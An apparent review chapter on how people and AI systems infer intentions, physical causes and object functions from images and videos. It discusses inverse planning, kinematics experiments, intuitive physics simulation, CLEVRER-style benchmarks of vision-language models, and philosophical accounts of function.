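*Learning to understand others' actions* gives the example of someone in the street with a raised hand, who could be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. *Predicting the Future* (2005) summarises an experiment by Marco Iacoboni and colleagues in which people watched clips of a hand grasping a mug. In some clips, a teapot and a neat plate of cookies on the table suggested that the person was about to drink. In others, crumbs and a crumpled napkin suggested that the person was clearing up.

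The researchers found more activity in a brain area associated with mirror neurons when people saw the grasp in one of these settings than when they saw it alone. They concluded that mirror neurons respond to intentions as well as actions. Jacob replies that viewers may have worked out the intention from the table first, and their mirror neurons may then have responded to that conclusion. On either account, the objects on the table help viewers tell drinking from clearing up.

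### Inverse planning

Jekyll and Hyde is an extreme case because the movement gives no evidence at all about the aim. Movements usually give some, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, developed a way to calculate how much. Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do. Inverse planning starts with what someone did and works back to the goal, in three steps:

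1. Assume that the person, or "agent", acts fairly efficiently.
2. For each possible goal, calculate how probable the observed actions would be.
3. Use Bayes' rule to turn these into the probability of each goal given the actions.

Baker and colleagues applied this to agents moving through simple mazes. Each move has a cost, which is 1 for a step up, down or sideways and √2 for a diagonal step. Standing still also costs 1, because the agent is supposed to want to make progress. The model calculates the cheapest route to each goal and assumes that the agent usually, but not always, takes it:

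P(action | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal by that action)

The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the cheapest option. At 0 the agent moves at random, and as β grows the agent makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

Suppose a wall with a gap in it stands between an agent and two goals, A and B. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the choice between going round the wall and through the gap as a single action, and set β to 1. The agent goes round.

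| Goal | Cost of going round | Cost of going through the gap | Probability of going round | Probability of the goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 8 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The final column assumes that A and B were equally probable at the start. The agent is probably heading for A, because an agent heading for B would have saved effort by using the gap. If β is 2, meaning the agent is more reliable, the probability of A rises to 0.98. If β is 0, it stays at 0.5, because the agent moves at random and its route gives no evidence of its goal.

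If the wall has no gap, the agent has to go round it whichever goal it is heading for. The probability of going round is then 1 for both goals, so the observer learns nothing about the goal from the movement, just as with Jekyll's scalpel. How much a movement reveals therefore depends on what else the agent could have done.

To test the method, Baker and colleagues showed 16 people short animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals. They told participants that the dots were intelligent aliens, each moving towards one of the goals. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. The 99 animations differed in the position of one goal, the shape of the wall, the path and the moment of the pause.

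The researchers compared the ratings with the probabilities from several models using correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall exactly together. The correlation was 0.82 for a model in which the agent keeps one goal throughout, 0.93 when the agent can stop at an intermediate destination, and 0.97 when the agent can change its goal.

A correlation of 0.97 is very high, but a much simpler rule reached 0.96. It used only the agent's latest move and favoured whichever goal that move approached. All the models gave similar answers on most of the animations, so the overall fit is weak evidence that people do anything like inverse planning.

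The better evidence comes from a few animations in which the agent had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, and its latest moves fitted goals A and B equally well. Under the simple rule, the two goals were about equally likely, but people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as we would expect if they remembered that the agent had passed up a shortcut to B.

The maze also made the problem easier than it is in a photograph. Participants saw the agent's whole path and a complete map from above, with every possible goal marked by a letter. Someone looking at a photograph of a kitchen has to think of the possible goals and judge what each would require. Baker and colleagues mention a head chef who sends a cook for two eggs, a sensible step towards either a frittata or a soufflé. A viewer who knew of only one of these dishes would be too sure of what the eggs were for.

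### Asking "how" and "why" about the same photograph

Psychologists have also looked for a difference in the brain between recognising an action and inferring its aim. They use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of where neurons are more active. As the psychologist Bob Spunt explains, to capture an ability in a brain scan, researchers need to control when people use it. One way to do this is to keep the pictures the same and change the question.

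Spunt, Satpute and Lieberman (2011) showed people films of ordinary actions and varied whether the viewers thought about how or why the person was doing them. Thinking about why, rather than how, produced more activity in parts of the "mentalising" network, a set of brain regions that respond when people think about mental states.

Spunt and Adolphs (2014) turned this into a quicker test with photographs and yes-or-no questions. According to *Neural Correlates of Mentalizing Altered in Childhood Trauma and Cocaine Use Disorder*, which later used the test, each photograph shows a familiar hand action or facial expression and appears twice, once with a "why" question and once with a "how" question. For a photograph of someone looking down, the "why" question might be about self-doubt and the "how" question about the direction of the gaze. For a hand action, *Null results of oxytocin and vasopressin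 administration on mentalizing* gives the examples "Is the person helping someone?" (why) and "Is the person reaching?" (how). Because both kinds of question use the same photographs, differences between the images cannot explain a difference in brain activity between "why" and "how" questions.

The "why" questions reliably produce more activity in the mentalising network, and the "how" questions produce more in regions that researchers associate with mirror neurons. *Asking 'why?' enhances theory of mind when evaluating harm but not purity* reports the same contrast for moral violations. "Why" produced more activity than "how" in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a mentalising region behind the forehead (t = 4.65, where t is the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty). "How" produced more in the premotor cortex (t = 4.65) and the inferior parietal cortex (t = 4.71), which help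 to represent actions.

The studies support treating "Is the person reaching?" and "Is the person helping someone?" as different tasks, because the first is a recognition question and the second requires an inference. They don't show what knowledge people use to answer the "why" questions, or that a machine needs a separate component for each task. In these experiments, "how" questions ask only about the visible movement, not about a mechanism.

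### Intentions in 59,000 film stills

*VisualCOMET* (2020) tested how well a program could write descriptions of people's intentions without choosing from a list of possible goals. The researchers used about 59,000 film images that Zellers and colleagues had collected. For each image, paid annotators described the place and two or three events, such as a man struggling to stay afloat, and wrote what the person intended, such as to stay alive. Other annotators added what had probably happened before and what would probably happen next. This produced about 1.47 million statements, including 295,080 about intentions.

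Annotators who wrote about earlier and later events saw short clips from the film on either side of the still, partly so that they would avoid true but trivial statements, such as that the person "needed to be born". For intentions, annotators had only the still, so these statements are informed guesses. In many cases, a clip would not have settled what the person intended.

The researchers trained versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write such statements. Some versions received features of the image and of each person in it, some received the annotators' description of the event and the place, and some received both. For 200 images, three people judged whether each statement was likely, given the image. The table gives the percentage of intentions that at least two of the three judged likely.

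| What the program received | Intentions judged likely |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.9% |
| Image | 34.8% |
| Annotators' description | 52.6% |
| Image and annotators' description | 63.5% |
| (Intentions written by annotators) | 84.5% |

The description was more useful than the image, but adding the image raised the score by another 10.9 percentage points. In one example, the description of a man serving food did not mention that he was a waiter, and the program given only the description predicted that he would ask for a menu, as a guest would. The program given both identified him as a waiter from the image.

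Every version of the program started with what GPT-2 had learned from text, so the table does not show that knowledge from text matters more than seeing. The description added a person's account of the particular image. The annotators wrote it at the same time as the intentions, and the researchers had asked them for informative events instead of simple ones like "standing". One description said that a woman at a party was alone and feeling awkward, which gave the reader much of what a viewer would have to infer from the image.

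The researchers also tested descriptions written by a program. When these replaced the annotators' descriptions, the score for intentions fell from 63.5 to 37.5 per cent in the version that used both image and text. This version had the same general knowledge in both cases, so most of its advantage had come from a person's reading of the scene. Supplying the correct action and scene had helped much less in Vondrick and colleagues' motives experiment, probably because a label such as "sitting" contains far less information than a sentence about what someone is doing and with whom.

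The judges accepted only 84.5 per cent of the intentions that the annotators wrote. Some of the rejected ones were presumably careless, but others may have been reasonable readings that the judges did not share. GPT-2 is also far smaller than today's language models, so the 21-point gap between the best program and the annotators is a poor guide to what machines can do now.

### Can people see intentions in movement?

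The case of Jekyll and Hyde would be unrepresentative of everyday life if people's intentions were usually visible in how they move. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel demonstrated this possibility in 1944 with an animation of simple geometric shapes. Jacob reports that adults who watch such films use verbs like "chase", "attack" and "comfort". The shapes have no faces or hands, and there is almost no setting.

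Twelve-month-olds also respond to such films, preferring a shape that helped a circle up a slope to one that hindered it. Baker and colleagues add that adults still see the shapes as having minds even when experimenters tell them not to.

These films show that motion alone can give viewers a strong impression of intention with little effort, but they do not show that the impression is accurate. A triangle has no intentions, so viewers who see it as chasing a circle are wrong about the triangle, although they may be right about what the animator meant.

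To find out whether such impressions are accurate, researchers need real people with known aims. Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues (2015), in *Intentions in the Brain*, review such experiments and reply directly to Jacob and Jeannerod. They argue that Hyde would not make the same movement as Jekyll, because an intention affects how people reach for and hold an object. People who grasp a bottle to pour from it extend their middle and ring fingers more than people who mean to move it, throw it or pass it to someone. They suggest that an observer could therefore tell Jekyll from Hyde by how he picks up the scalpel. In terms of Bayes' rule, they deny that the first ratio is 1. However, their evidence comes from bottles and similar objects, and the movements for healing and hurting with a scalpel might differ less than those for pouring and throwing.

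In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) tested how much a person's grasp reveals about their intention. They recorded 17 people reaching for a bottle, either to drink from it or to pour water into a glass, and measured 16 features of each movement, including the height of the wrist. A statistical classifier using these measurements identified the intention correctly for 92.3 per cent of the movements.

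Human viewers did far worse. They watched clips that stopped when the fingers touched the bottle, then judged whether the person meant to drink or pour and rated their confidence. Cavallo and colleagues summarised the answers as the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a viewer would rate a randomly chosen pouring grasp as more likely to be for pouring than a randomly chosen drinking grasp. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Viewers averaged 0.61 on the 100 most typical grasps and 0.53 on a set of 256 that also included less typical ones. The second score was not reliably better than guessing.

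Viewers did better when the researchers picked grasps with the features that people seemed to rely on, judging 67.7 per cent of them correctly. In *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features*, accuracy reached 74 per cent for drinking and 73 per cent for pouring. If a viewer starts out thinking the two equally likely, a judgement of "drinking" with that accuracy raises the probability of drinking from 0.5 to about 0.73. That is useful evidence, but a viewer who had good reason to expect pouring should often still expect it.

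Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021) used a more natural view in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*. Their clips showed an actor's whole upper body from across a table. The actor wore a hat that hid the eyes and reached for a cup, either to drink from it or to put it somewhere else. Among 30 people tested in a laboratory, the typical participant identified the aim correctly 50.8 per cent of the time. In a larger online experiment the average was 46.9 per cent, and the results were 25 times as likely if people could not do better than chance as if they could.

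Unlike Cavallo and colleagues, Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure the movements, so they could not tell whether viewers had missed evidence of intention or the grasps contained too little of it. Either would make movement a weak guide to intention at the dinner table. Together, the two studies suggest that people can recognise the purpose of some grasps but not of many others.

A still image removes most of the available evidence. A single frame from one of Heider and Simmel's films would show a triangle some distance from a circle, with no sign of a chase. For the bottle, the features that best predicted viewers' answers came from different moments, including the sideways position of the wrist halfway through the reach, its height at 70 per cent and the angle of the hand at 80 per cent. A photograph can capture only one of those moments and cannot show speed. But these experiments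 used moving clips, so they don't measure exactly how much a single frame would lose. A photograph taken just before the fingers touch the bottle might preserve a good deal of the evidence, and a system with very precise measurements might use it better than people do.

People tend to extend their fingers when they are about to pour, but a viewer can infer that intention from the grasp only after learning this pattern, perhaps by watching many hands. The experiments on movement are therefore evidence that movements with different intentions don't always look alike, but not that viewers can do without background knowledge.

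Cavallo and colleagues suggest that people combine evidence from the setting and the movement. The setting narrows the possible intentions before the hand moves, and the movement helps to choose among them. In a photograph of a hand about to close on a bottle, the height of the wrist may be hard to judge, but an empty glass next to the bottle is easy to see.

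## Causes: inferring unseen events and forces from an image

If the empty glass next to the bottle were lying on its side, a viewer would ask what knocked it over. This question is about a physical cause rather than an intention, and the viewer usually has to answer it without having seen the event.

A cause makes a difference to what happens. If someone's elbow knocks over a glass, then in simple cases the glass would still be standing if the elbow hadn't hit it. Checking what would have happened without the elbow is a less reliable test when there is a backup cause. If a cat was about to knock over the same glass, the elbow still caused the fall, even though the glass would have fallen anyway.

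Correlation and sequence are easy to mistake for causation. Things are correlated if they tend to occur together, as open umbrellas and wet pavements do. A program that learned from thousands of street photographs could use either to predict the other, but closing the umbrellas would not dry the pavement, because rain causes both. An earlier event may also have no effect on a later one. Someone might have switched on the radio a second before the glass fell, without contributing to the fall.

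Sarkar and colleagues describe structural causal models, which represent these differences explicitly. Each variable in such a model is a function of its direct causes and a noise term for everything the model leaves out. Whether the pavement is wet would depend on rain and perhaps street cleaning, but not on umbrellas, so closing the umbrellas in the model leaves the pavement wet.

Zhu and colleagues describe a program that learned causal links from videos of people opening doors, turning on lights and using computers. At each step, it added the link that most improved the match between its model and the videos. Its highest-scoring links agreed with what people perceived as causes. The model could also infer that a monitor was blank because nobody had used it and the screensaver had started. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that observation alone cannot guarantee that the program has found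 the true causes.

### What a photograph leaves out

A photograph shows a single moment, so a viewer may have to work out what happened before it and which forces are acting during it. In Zhu and colleagues' picture of the dog on the glass table, gravity pulls the dog down, so if the dog is at rest, something must be pushing it up. A program that misses the table describes a physically impossible scene.

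The phrase "if the dog is at rest" matters because a dog in mid-jump is also in the air with nothing under it. The viewer has to judge from the dog's posture whether it is standing or jumping, which takes some knowledge of how dogs do both.

The same picture shows a kettle, and viewers can tell that water is about to come out of it. They have to assume that there is water inside, which they cannot see, and know that gravity will carry it out through the spout. If the kettle were empty, the photograph might look the same, but nothing would come out.

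Zhu and colleagues use the term "fluents" for states of objects that can change, such as whether a cup is full or a door is locked. Because actions change fluents, the fluents in a scene are a partial record of what people have done there. An empty cup with a brown ring inside suggests that someone has drunk coffee.

Reconstructing the past from such traces is a form of abductive inference. *When it all falls down*, a study of how people reason about physical events, gives the example of a trail left by a ball rolling across a sandy beach. Someone dragging a stick might have left a similar trail. Physical events are often harder to reconstruct than to predict, because different starting points can lead to nearly the same result. A ball that has rolled to a stop in the grass might have come from a gentle throw nearby or a hard one further away. Friction has turned its energy into heat, and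 its final position doesn't show how fast it was going.

People also find it harder to reason about motion from still images. According to Zhu and colleagues, early experiments asked people to predict from a static picture how a movement would continue, and their answers sometimes departed strikingly from Newton's laws. People did much better in later studies that showed the motion and its context. But Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, point out that most participants typically gave the correct answer even in the early experiments.

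### Pearl's three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Association is about which things go together, intervention is about what would happen if someone changed something, and a counterfactual is about what would have happened if something had been different. In *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning*, Hoang and Hasan (2026) use these levels to test whether models can write out chains of causes, and illustrate the levels with a photograph of a beach.

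| Level | Usual notation | Question about the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Association | P(Y given X) | What colour is the umbrella on the far left? |
| Intervention | P(Y given do(X)) | What would a strong wind from the mountains do to the umbrellas? |
| Counterfactual | P(Y if X had been different, given what happened) | How would the scene differ if it were a holiday weekend? |

The term "do(X)" means that someone or something sets X from outside, regardless of its usual causes. Seeing a closed umbrella is evidence against rain, but closing an umbrella does not affect the weather.

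The question about colour tests recognition rather than association. A better example of association would be whether the shadows suggest morning or midday. The suggested answer to the holiday question, that the beach would be more crowded with fewer visible umbrellas, is also doubtful, because a crowd would probably bring more umbrellas. Hoang and Hasan had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write the questions and answers. Nobody can check the holiday answer, because there is no photograph of the same day as a holiday.

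An umbrella that has already blown over makes the difference between intervention and counterfactual easier to see. "Do open umbrellas fall over in strong wind?" is about an intervention, while "Would this one have stayed up if its owner had closed it?" is about a counterfactual. To answer the second question, a viewer has to estimate from the fall how strong the wind was and how firmly the pole stood in the sand, then imagine the umbrella closed under the same conditions and work out the result. Many explanations of single events depend on counterfactual judgements. For example, someone who blames the wind for the fallen umbrella usually implies that it would be standing if there had been no wind.

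### Simulating a tower of blocks

Battaglia and colleagues proposed that people make physical judgements with an "intuitive physics engine", a mental process similar to the software that moves objects in video games. It works in three steps:

1. Construct a three-dimensional model of the scene, then shift the objects slightly at random, because people do not see positions exactly. Small random forces, such as a light tap, may be added as well.
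2. Simulate what happens next by applying simple physical rules over many short intervals.
3. Repeat this with different random shifts and combine the outcomes.

For a tower of blocks, the model's answer to "Will it fall?" is the proportion of blocks that fall, averaged over the simulations:

answer ≈ (1/N) × Σ (proportion of blocks that fall in simulation i)

Random shifts in the blocks' simulated positions can greatly change the predicted outcome. Suppose one block rests on another, with its centre of mass inside the supporting edge by a tenth of a block's width. The block would stay there if its position were known exactly. But if the viewer's error about its position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 block widths, the block falls in about 31 per cent of simulations. If a tower had nine such joints that failed independently, at least one would fail in about 96 per cent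 of simulations. Real joints are not independent, since each block's weight affects those below, but the example shows why a balanced tower can look almost certain to collapse.

Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people 60 towers of 10 blocks each and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether each tower would fall. People's average ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the answers of a model that simulates physics with random shifts and extra forces. Their correlation with exact physics, which leaves these out, was only 0.64. People agreed with exact physics on just 66 per cent of judgements, so the model fitted their mistakes as well as their successes. For example, people rated one delicately balanced tower among the least stable, as the model predicted, although it would stand.

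Further experiments changed the question or the objects. In each case, the researchers compared the full model with one that ignored something relevant.

| Judgement | Correlation, full model | Correlation, simpler model | What the simpler model ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | 0.92 | 0.64 | Uncertainty |
| In which direction? | 0.80 | 0.61 | Uncertainty |
| Will it fall, if some blocks are heavier? | 0.80 | 0.63 | Differences in weight |
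| Which colour of block will fall off a bumped table? | 0.89 | 0.68 | Obstacles on the table |

The variation in people's answers suggested that they ran only about three to seven rough simulations per judgement, which was enough to approximate the model's predictions.

These correlations don't prove that people simulate anything, and an older theory is that they learn rules from experience. For example, someone who has seen a half-supported cup fall from a table might expect a half-supported plate to fall too (*Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*). Battaglia and colleagues found that combinations of simple geometric features, such as the tower's height, predicted people's judgements less well than simulation did. But Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019) could predict whether towers were stable from the internal features of two neural networks trained for other tasks,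 one to classify photographs and the other to reconstruct pictures of towers. The same feature best predicted both the answers from these networks and people's answers, so people may judge some towers by their appearance without simulating a fall.

Both theories require knowledge of how objects behave, in the form of rules, learned visual patterns or a simulator. A simulator has the advantage of being able to answer new questions about the same scene, including questions about causes, because a viewer can remove an object and run the simulation again. In an experiment that Zhu and colleagues describe, people judged whether one billiard ball had caused another to go through a gate. The more certain they were that the outcome would have been different without the first ball, the more strongly they judged that ball to be the cause. Their eye movements suggested that they were imagining where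 the second ball would have gone.

This method also works for objects that are not moving. Battaglia and colleagues note that viewers can tell from a photograph of a workshop that the tools would fall if someone took the table away. The same reasoning shows that the glass table is holding up the dog.

### Collisions in CLEVRER

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) tests the recognition of events separately from reasoning about their causes. It contains 20,000 five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop, with more than 300,000 questions. A physics engine generated the motion, so the researchers knew what happened, what would happen next and what would have happened without a particular object.

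Descriptive questions ask about the video itself, such as how many metal objects are moving when it ends. Explanatory questions ask which objects or events were responsible for a collision. Predictive questions ask what will happen after the video ends, and counterfactual questions ask what would have happened without, for example, the grey object. Descriptive questions have one-word answers, but for the other types a program has to judge every listed option correctly to get the question right.

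The table shows the percentage of questions that several systems answered correctly.

| System | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 29.2 | 8.1 | 25.5 | 10.3 |
| MAC | 85.6 | 12.5 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| MAC with labelled objects | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |

MAC is a neural network that learns which parts of the video and question to focus on. It answered most descriptive questions correctly but scored close to chance on the other types, and below chance on predictive questions. Giving the network each object's outline, colour, material and shape helped, but a large gap remained.

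Yi and colleagues then built NS-DR, which has a separate dynamics model. One neural network finds the objects in each frame. A second, the dynamics model, learns how objects move and collide, so it can predict their paths after the video ends or recalculate them with one object removed. A third translates the question into a short program, which ordinary code runs on the list of objects and events.

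The improvement on counterfactual questions, from 25.1 to 42.2 per cent, is to be expected from a system that can recalculate the collisions. The much larger improvement on explanatory questions has a different source. Another version of NS-DR used its dynamics model only for future and counterfactual motion, and detected collisions in the video from sudden changes in velocity, but still answered 74.3 per cent of explanatory questions correctly. For these questions, an accurate record of the objects and an explicit program were nearly enough. NS-DR also had training that most of the other systems lacked, including outlines of objects and sample programs for questions, so the table does not isolate the effect of the dynamics model.

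In CLEVRER, if a sphere hits a cube and then a cylinder, the collision with the cube counts as "responsible" for the collision with the cylinder, even if the cube barely deflected the sphere and the sphere would have hit the cylinder anyway. A program can therefore answer the explanatory questions by tracing which objects collided and in what order. These questions are less demanding than their name suggests, and the counterfactual ones are a better test of whether a system can tell causes from earlier events.

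### Newer models and simulated worlds

Vision-language models have since improved on these questions. *Asking the World* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 1,000 CLEVRER videos, leaving out descriptive questions. A month earlier, the same team had built a simulation system, which *PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested on the same videos. In the percentages below, a question again counts as correct only if every option is answered correctly.

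| System | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash without the video (blind baseline) | 27.0 | 24.7 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.3 | 42.7 | 16.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.2 | 85.7 | 51.3 |
| Simulation system of Yang and colleagues | 77.0 | 67.0 | 70.6 |
| Simulation system of Zeng and colleagues | 83.9 | 88.6 | 75.2 |

GPT-5.5 did better on counterfactual questions than NS-DR had, although it wasn't built for this test and received only eight frames from each video. It still got about half of the questions wrong, but those errors don't show how well it could do with the whole video.

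Both simulation systems use Gemini 3 Flash, but give it tools for turning the video into a physical model. Other programs outline the objects, reconstruct their shapes and track their positions. An optimisation program then searches for the friction, bounciness and starting speeds that would make the simulated objects follow the observed paths. To answer a counterfactual question about what would happen without an object, the system removes that object and reruns the simulation. A viewer reasoning about the fallen umbrella follows the same steps, estimating the hidden conditions, changing one thing and working out the result.

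To find out which parts of their system help, Zeng and colleagues compared versions of it on 100 videos. One version gave Gemini the outlines, tracks and shapes of the objects but no simulator. Even with this detailed account of what was where and when, it answered only 9.7 per cent of the counterfactual questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Adding a single simulation raised this to 70.8 per cent.

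Gemini could not reliably calculate where several objects would go after one of them disappeared, but this does not mean it lacked common sense about collisions. Its training text certainly included the fact that a ball keeps its course if nothing hits it. The simulator supplied a method of calculation rather than more facts.

General laws of physics were not enough either. When Zeng and colleagues kept the simulator but replaced the optimisation program with random search, accuracy over all question types fell from 82.8 to 43.5 per cent. Random search was allowed the same number of simulations but found poorer values for friction and the other unknowns, so the simulator still followed the laws of physics but matched the conditions in the video less closely.

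Some physical properties cannot be recovered from a video at all. In a head-on collision between objects 1 and 2, the change in the velocity of object 1 is:

change in v₁ = −(1 + e) × (v₁ − v₂) × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the velocities before the collision, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and e measures how bouncy the collision is. If both objects were ten times as heavy, the fraction m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) would stay the same and so would the motion. The video can show that one object is twice as heavy as another, but not whether they weigh one and two grams or one and two kilograms. If no collision or chain of collisions connects two objects, the video may not reveal their relative masses either. In such cases, Yang and colleagues' system uses values from objects that look similar and the language model's predictions about materials. This is a Bayesian prior from outside the video.

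Simulation helped much less on some other tests. On Physion++, which requires inferring hidden properties such as mass and friction to predict whether objects will touch, Yang and colleagues' system scored 59.6 per cent, against 58.1 for GPT-5.5 and about 49 for random answers. On ContPhy, which includes materials such as fluids and cloth, Zeng and colleagues' system scored higher than GPT-5.5 overall but lower on counterfactual questions (63.0 against 69.5 per cent). On 60 real videos of billiards, toy cars and bouncing balls, the same system scored 71.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 43.3. Simulators help most when the objects are easy to track and follow rules the simulator can represent.

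Having a model write out its reasoning does not replace calculation. In *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* (2026), researchers trained small video models to write out their reasoning about CLEVRER videos. Compared with a model trained only to get the final answer right, these models did better on descriptive questions, about the same on explanatory ones, and worse on predictive and counterfactual ones. The result may not apply to much larger models.

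### Causes in everyday videos

The objects in CLEVRER have simple shapes and no purposes, and they only move and collide. *CausalVQA* (Foss, Evans and colleagues, 2025) instead uses videos of real situations. Its questions cover what is happening, what will happen next, what would have happened if something had been different, what could happen under a given condition, and what someone should do to reach a goal. According to a summary in *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), leading models did significantly worse than people, particularly when they had to anticipate events or reason about hypothetical ones.

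Nobody can write a complete physics engine for a kitchen full of people, so researchers have tried generating the missing events as video. *Counterfactual World Models via Digital Twin-conditioned Video Diffusion* (2025) describes a program that predicts how a scene would continue if a condition changed, then generates a short video of it. A vision-language model is given this video along with the original. This raised accuracy on CausalVQA's anticipation questions to 62.5 per cent, 7.5 percentage points above the best alternative. The gains were smaller for descriptive questions, which concern things already in the original video. A generated video can look convincing and still be wrong, because the program has learned what usually happens and does not measure the forces in the scene.

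Another approach is to give models the intermediate causes. *CaST-Bench* (2026) contains questions that require a model to find several clues in a video and connect them in a chain. Models had difficulty with these questions, but their answers improved when they were given accurate chains tied to the right places and moments. This suggests that part of the difficulty is finding and linking the relevant events. But a correct chain already contains much of the explanation, so supplying one makes the task easier, as the annotators' descriptions did in *VisualCOMET*.

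### Can people see causation directly?

People may be able to see causes directly, without simulation or inference. Zhu and colleagues describe how the psychologist Albert Michotte studied this possibility with displays of moving shapes. Ball A moves towards ball B and stops on contact, and B immediately moves off at the same speed. Viewers see A launch B without feeling that they have worked this out, and they still see it when they know that the balls are only coloured patches on a screen.

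Small changes destroy the impression that A launches B. If B starts to move after a short delay, it appears to move by itself. A gap between the balls has a similar effect. If A keeps moving with B after they touch, viewers see A carrying B along instead.

Later experiments used adaptation, the weakening of a response after long exposure, to find out how early in visual processing this happens. After watching many launches, people were less likely to see causation in new displays, but only when these fell on the same part of the retina as the launches had. Colour adaptation also depends on retinal position, which suggests that the visual system detects launching at an early stage. Watching launches did not produce the same adaptation to carrying, so the visual system seems to treat the two as separate kinds of event.

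These experiments are good evidence that people can make some judgements about causes without deliberate reasoning. But the impression can be wrong, as with Heider and Simmel's triangles, because patches on a screen don't push each other. Viewers can also miss real causation. Pressing a doorbell causes a sound in another room, but a gap like the one between button and bell prevents people from seeing a launch. The visual system responds to a pattern of movement that usually means one object has pushed another. This works because real pushes normally involve contact and have immediate effects, an assumption about the world that people rely on without having to think about it.

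The displays also give viewers almost everything they need to identify the cause. Viewers see both balls and the contact between them, and hardly anything else could have made B move. A photograph of the two balls touching would not show whether A launched B, since A might be arriving, B might be leaving, or both might be at rest.

A photograph of a broken window is harder still, because the event is over and its cause may be gone. The viewer has to think of things that break windows, such as balls, burglars and storms, and know what each tends to leave behind. Glass on the carpet suggests that something came from outside. A football among the pieces makes a stray kick more likely, although a house with children might have had a football on the carpet anyway.

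## Functions: what an object is for and how it can be used

A viewer who sees a football among broken glass can guess that a stray kick broke the glass only if they know what people do with footballs. This is knowledge of the object's function, but "function" can mean several things. Suppose a photograph shows a wooden chair under a ceiling light that has gone out.

| Question | Kind of answer | Answer |
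|---|---|---|
| What is it? | Category | A chair |
| What could someone do with it? | Affordances | Sit on it, stand on it to change the bulb, wedge it under a door handle |
| What is it for? | Purpose | Sitting |

An affordance is an action that an object or place makes possible for a particular agent. A tall adult can reach a light bulb by standing on a chair, but a toddler cannot, even though the chair's category and purpose are the same for both.

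A chair with a cracked leg is still for sitting, but nobody can safely sit on it. A person can sit on a tree stump, although nobody made it for any purpose. An object's current use is separate from both its purpose and its possible uses. If a man is standing on a chair under a light with a new bulb in his hand, his intention to change the bulb explains why the chair is there better than the chair's purpose does.

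Category labels give only partial information about what an object is for and how it can be used. Most languages name many artefacts, the objects that people make, by what they do, and *Produced to Use* gives "screwdriver" and "paperclip" as examples. If a detector outputs "screwdriver", the purpose is more or less clear from the label. But the label doesn't indicate that a screwdriver can also prise the lid off a paint tin, and a detector has no label for a gadget it has never encountered.

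### Purpose as history

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but only pumping is its function, so a heart that pumped silently would have nothing wrong with it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functional explanation* describes functions as normative, meaning that things ought, in some sense, to perform them.

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a useful but too broad definition in 1973: the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. For example, a chair is in the dining room because people can sit on it, and they can sit there because the chair is in the room. But the definition also includes effects that are not functions. Suppose a pebble in a stream props up a larger rock, whose weight stops the current from carrying the pebble away. The pebble is there because it props up the rock, but propping up the rock is not its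 function.

Ruth Millikan's "proper functions" avoid this problem by adding a history of copying. Roughly, an item's proper function is the effect of earlier items of its kind that explains why they were copied. Garson's *Function and Teleology* applies the historical approach to windscreen wipers. Wipers are for clearing rain because earlier wipers cleared it and manufacturers kept making them for that reason, whereas the pebble is not a copy of anything. A wiper with perished rubber is still for clearing rain, even though it only smears the glass. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* argues that accounts without history cannot adequately explain things that are unable to perform their functions.

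The psychologist Paul Bloom argued in 1996 that an artefact's kind depends on its maker's intention. On his view, something is a chair if its maker intended it to be the same kind of thing as existing chairs and succeeded. Kelemen and Carey (2007) develop a related idea, the design stance. In their version, the function a designer intended determines an object's appearance, possible uses and kind.

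Children begin early to consider what an object's maker intended. Casler and Kelemen (2005) describe experiments in which an object was made for stretching clothes, but its owner uses it every day to exercise a bad back. Five-year-olds say that it is really for stretching clothes and belongs with laundry equipment. Younger children usually give objects of the same shape the same name. In *Children's reliance on creator's intent in extending names for artifacts*, Diesendruck, Markson and Bloom (2003) showed three-year-olds two objects of the same shape and explained why they looked alike although their makers had intended them to be different kinds of thing. The children then stopped relying on shape. These experiments are about how people classify artefacts, so they don't prove that an object's purpose depends on its maker's intention, but they do show that many people want to know that intention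 when they ask what something is for.

If history or intention determines purpose, two objects that look alike can have different purposes. One potter might make a plain clay cylinder for flowers, and another might make an identical one for wooden spoons. Photographs of the two would look the same, so a viewer couldn't tell from an image alone whether the cylinder is a vase or a spoon holder.

An image can still be strong evidence of purpose. Designers usually give things meant for sitting a level surface at about knee height, so this shape is much more likely in an object made for sitting than in one made for storing flour. A flower in the clay cylinder would also be evidence of its purpose. To use either cue, a viewer has to know what people make and how they use it.

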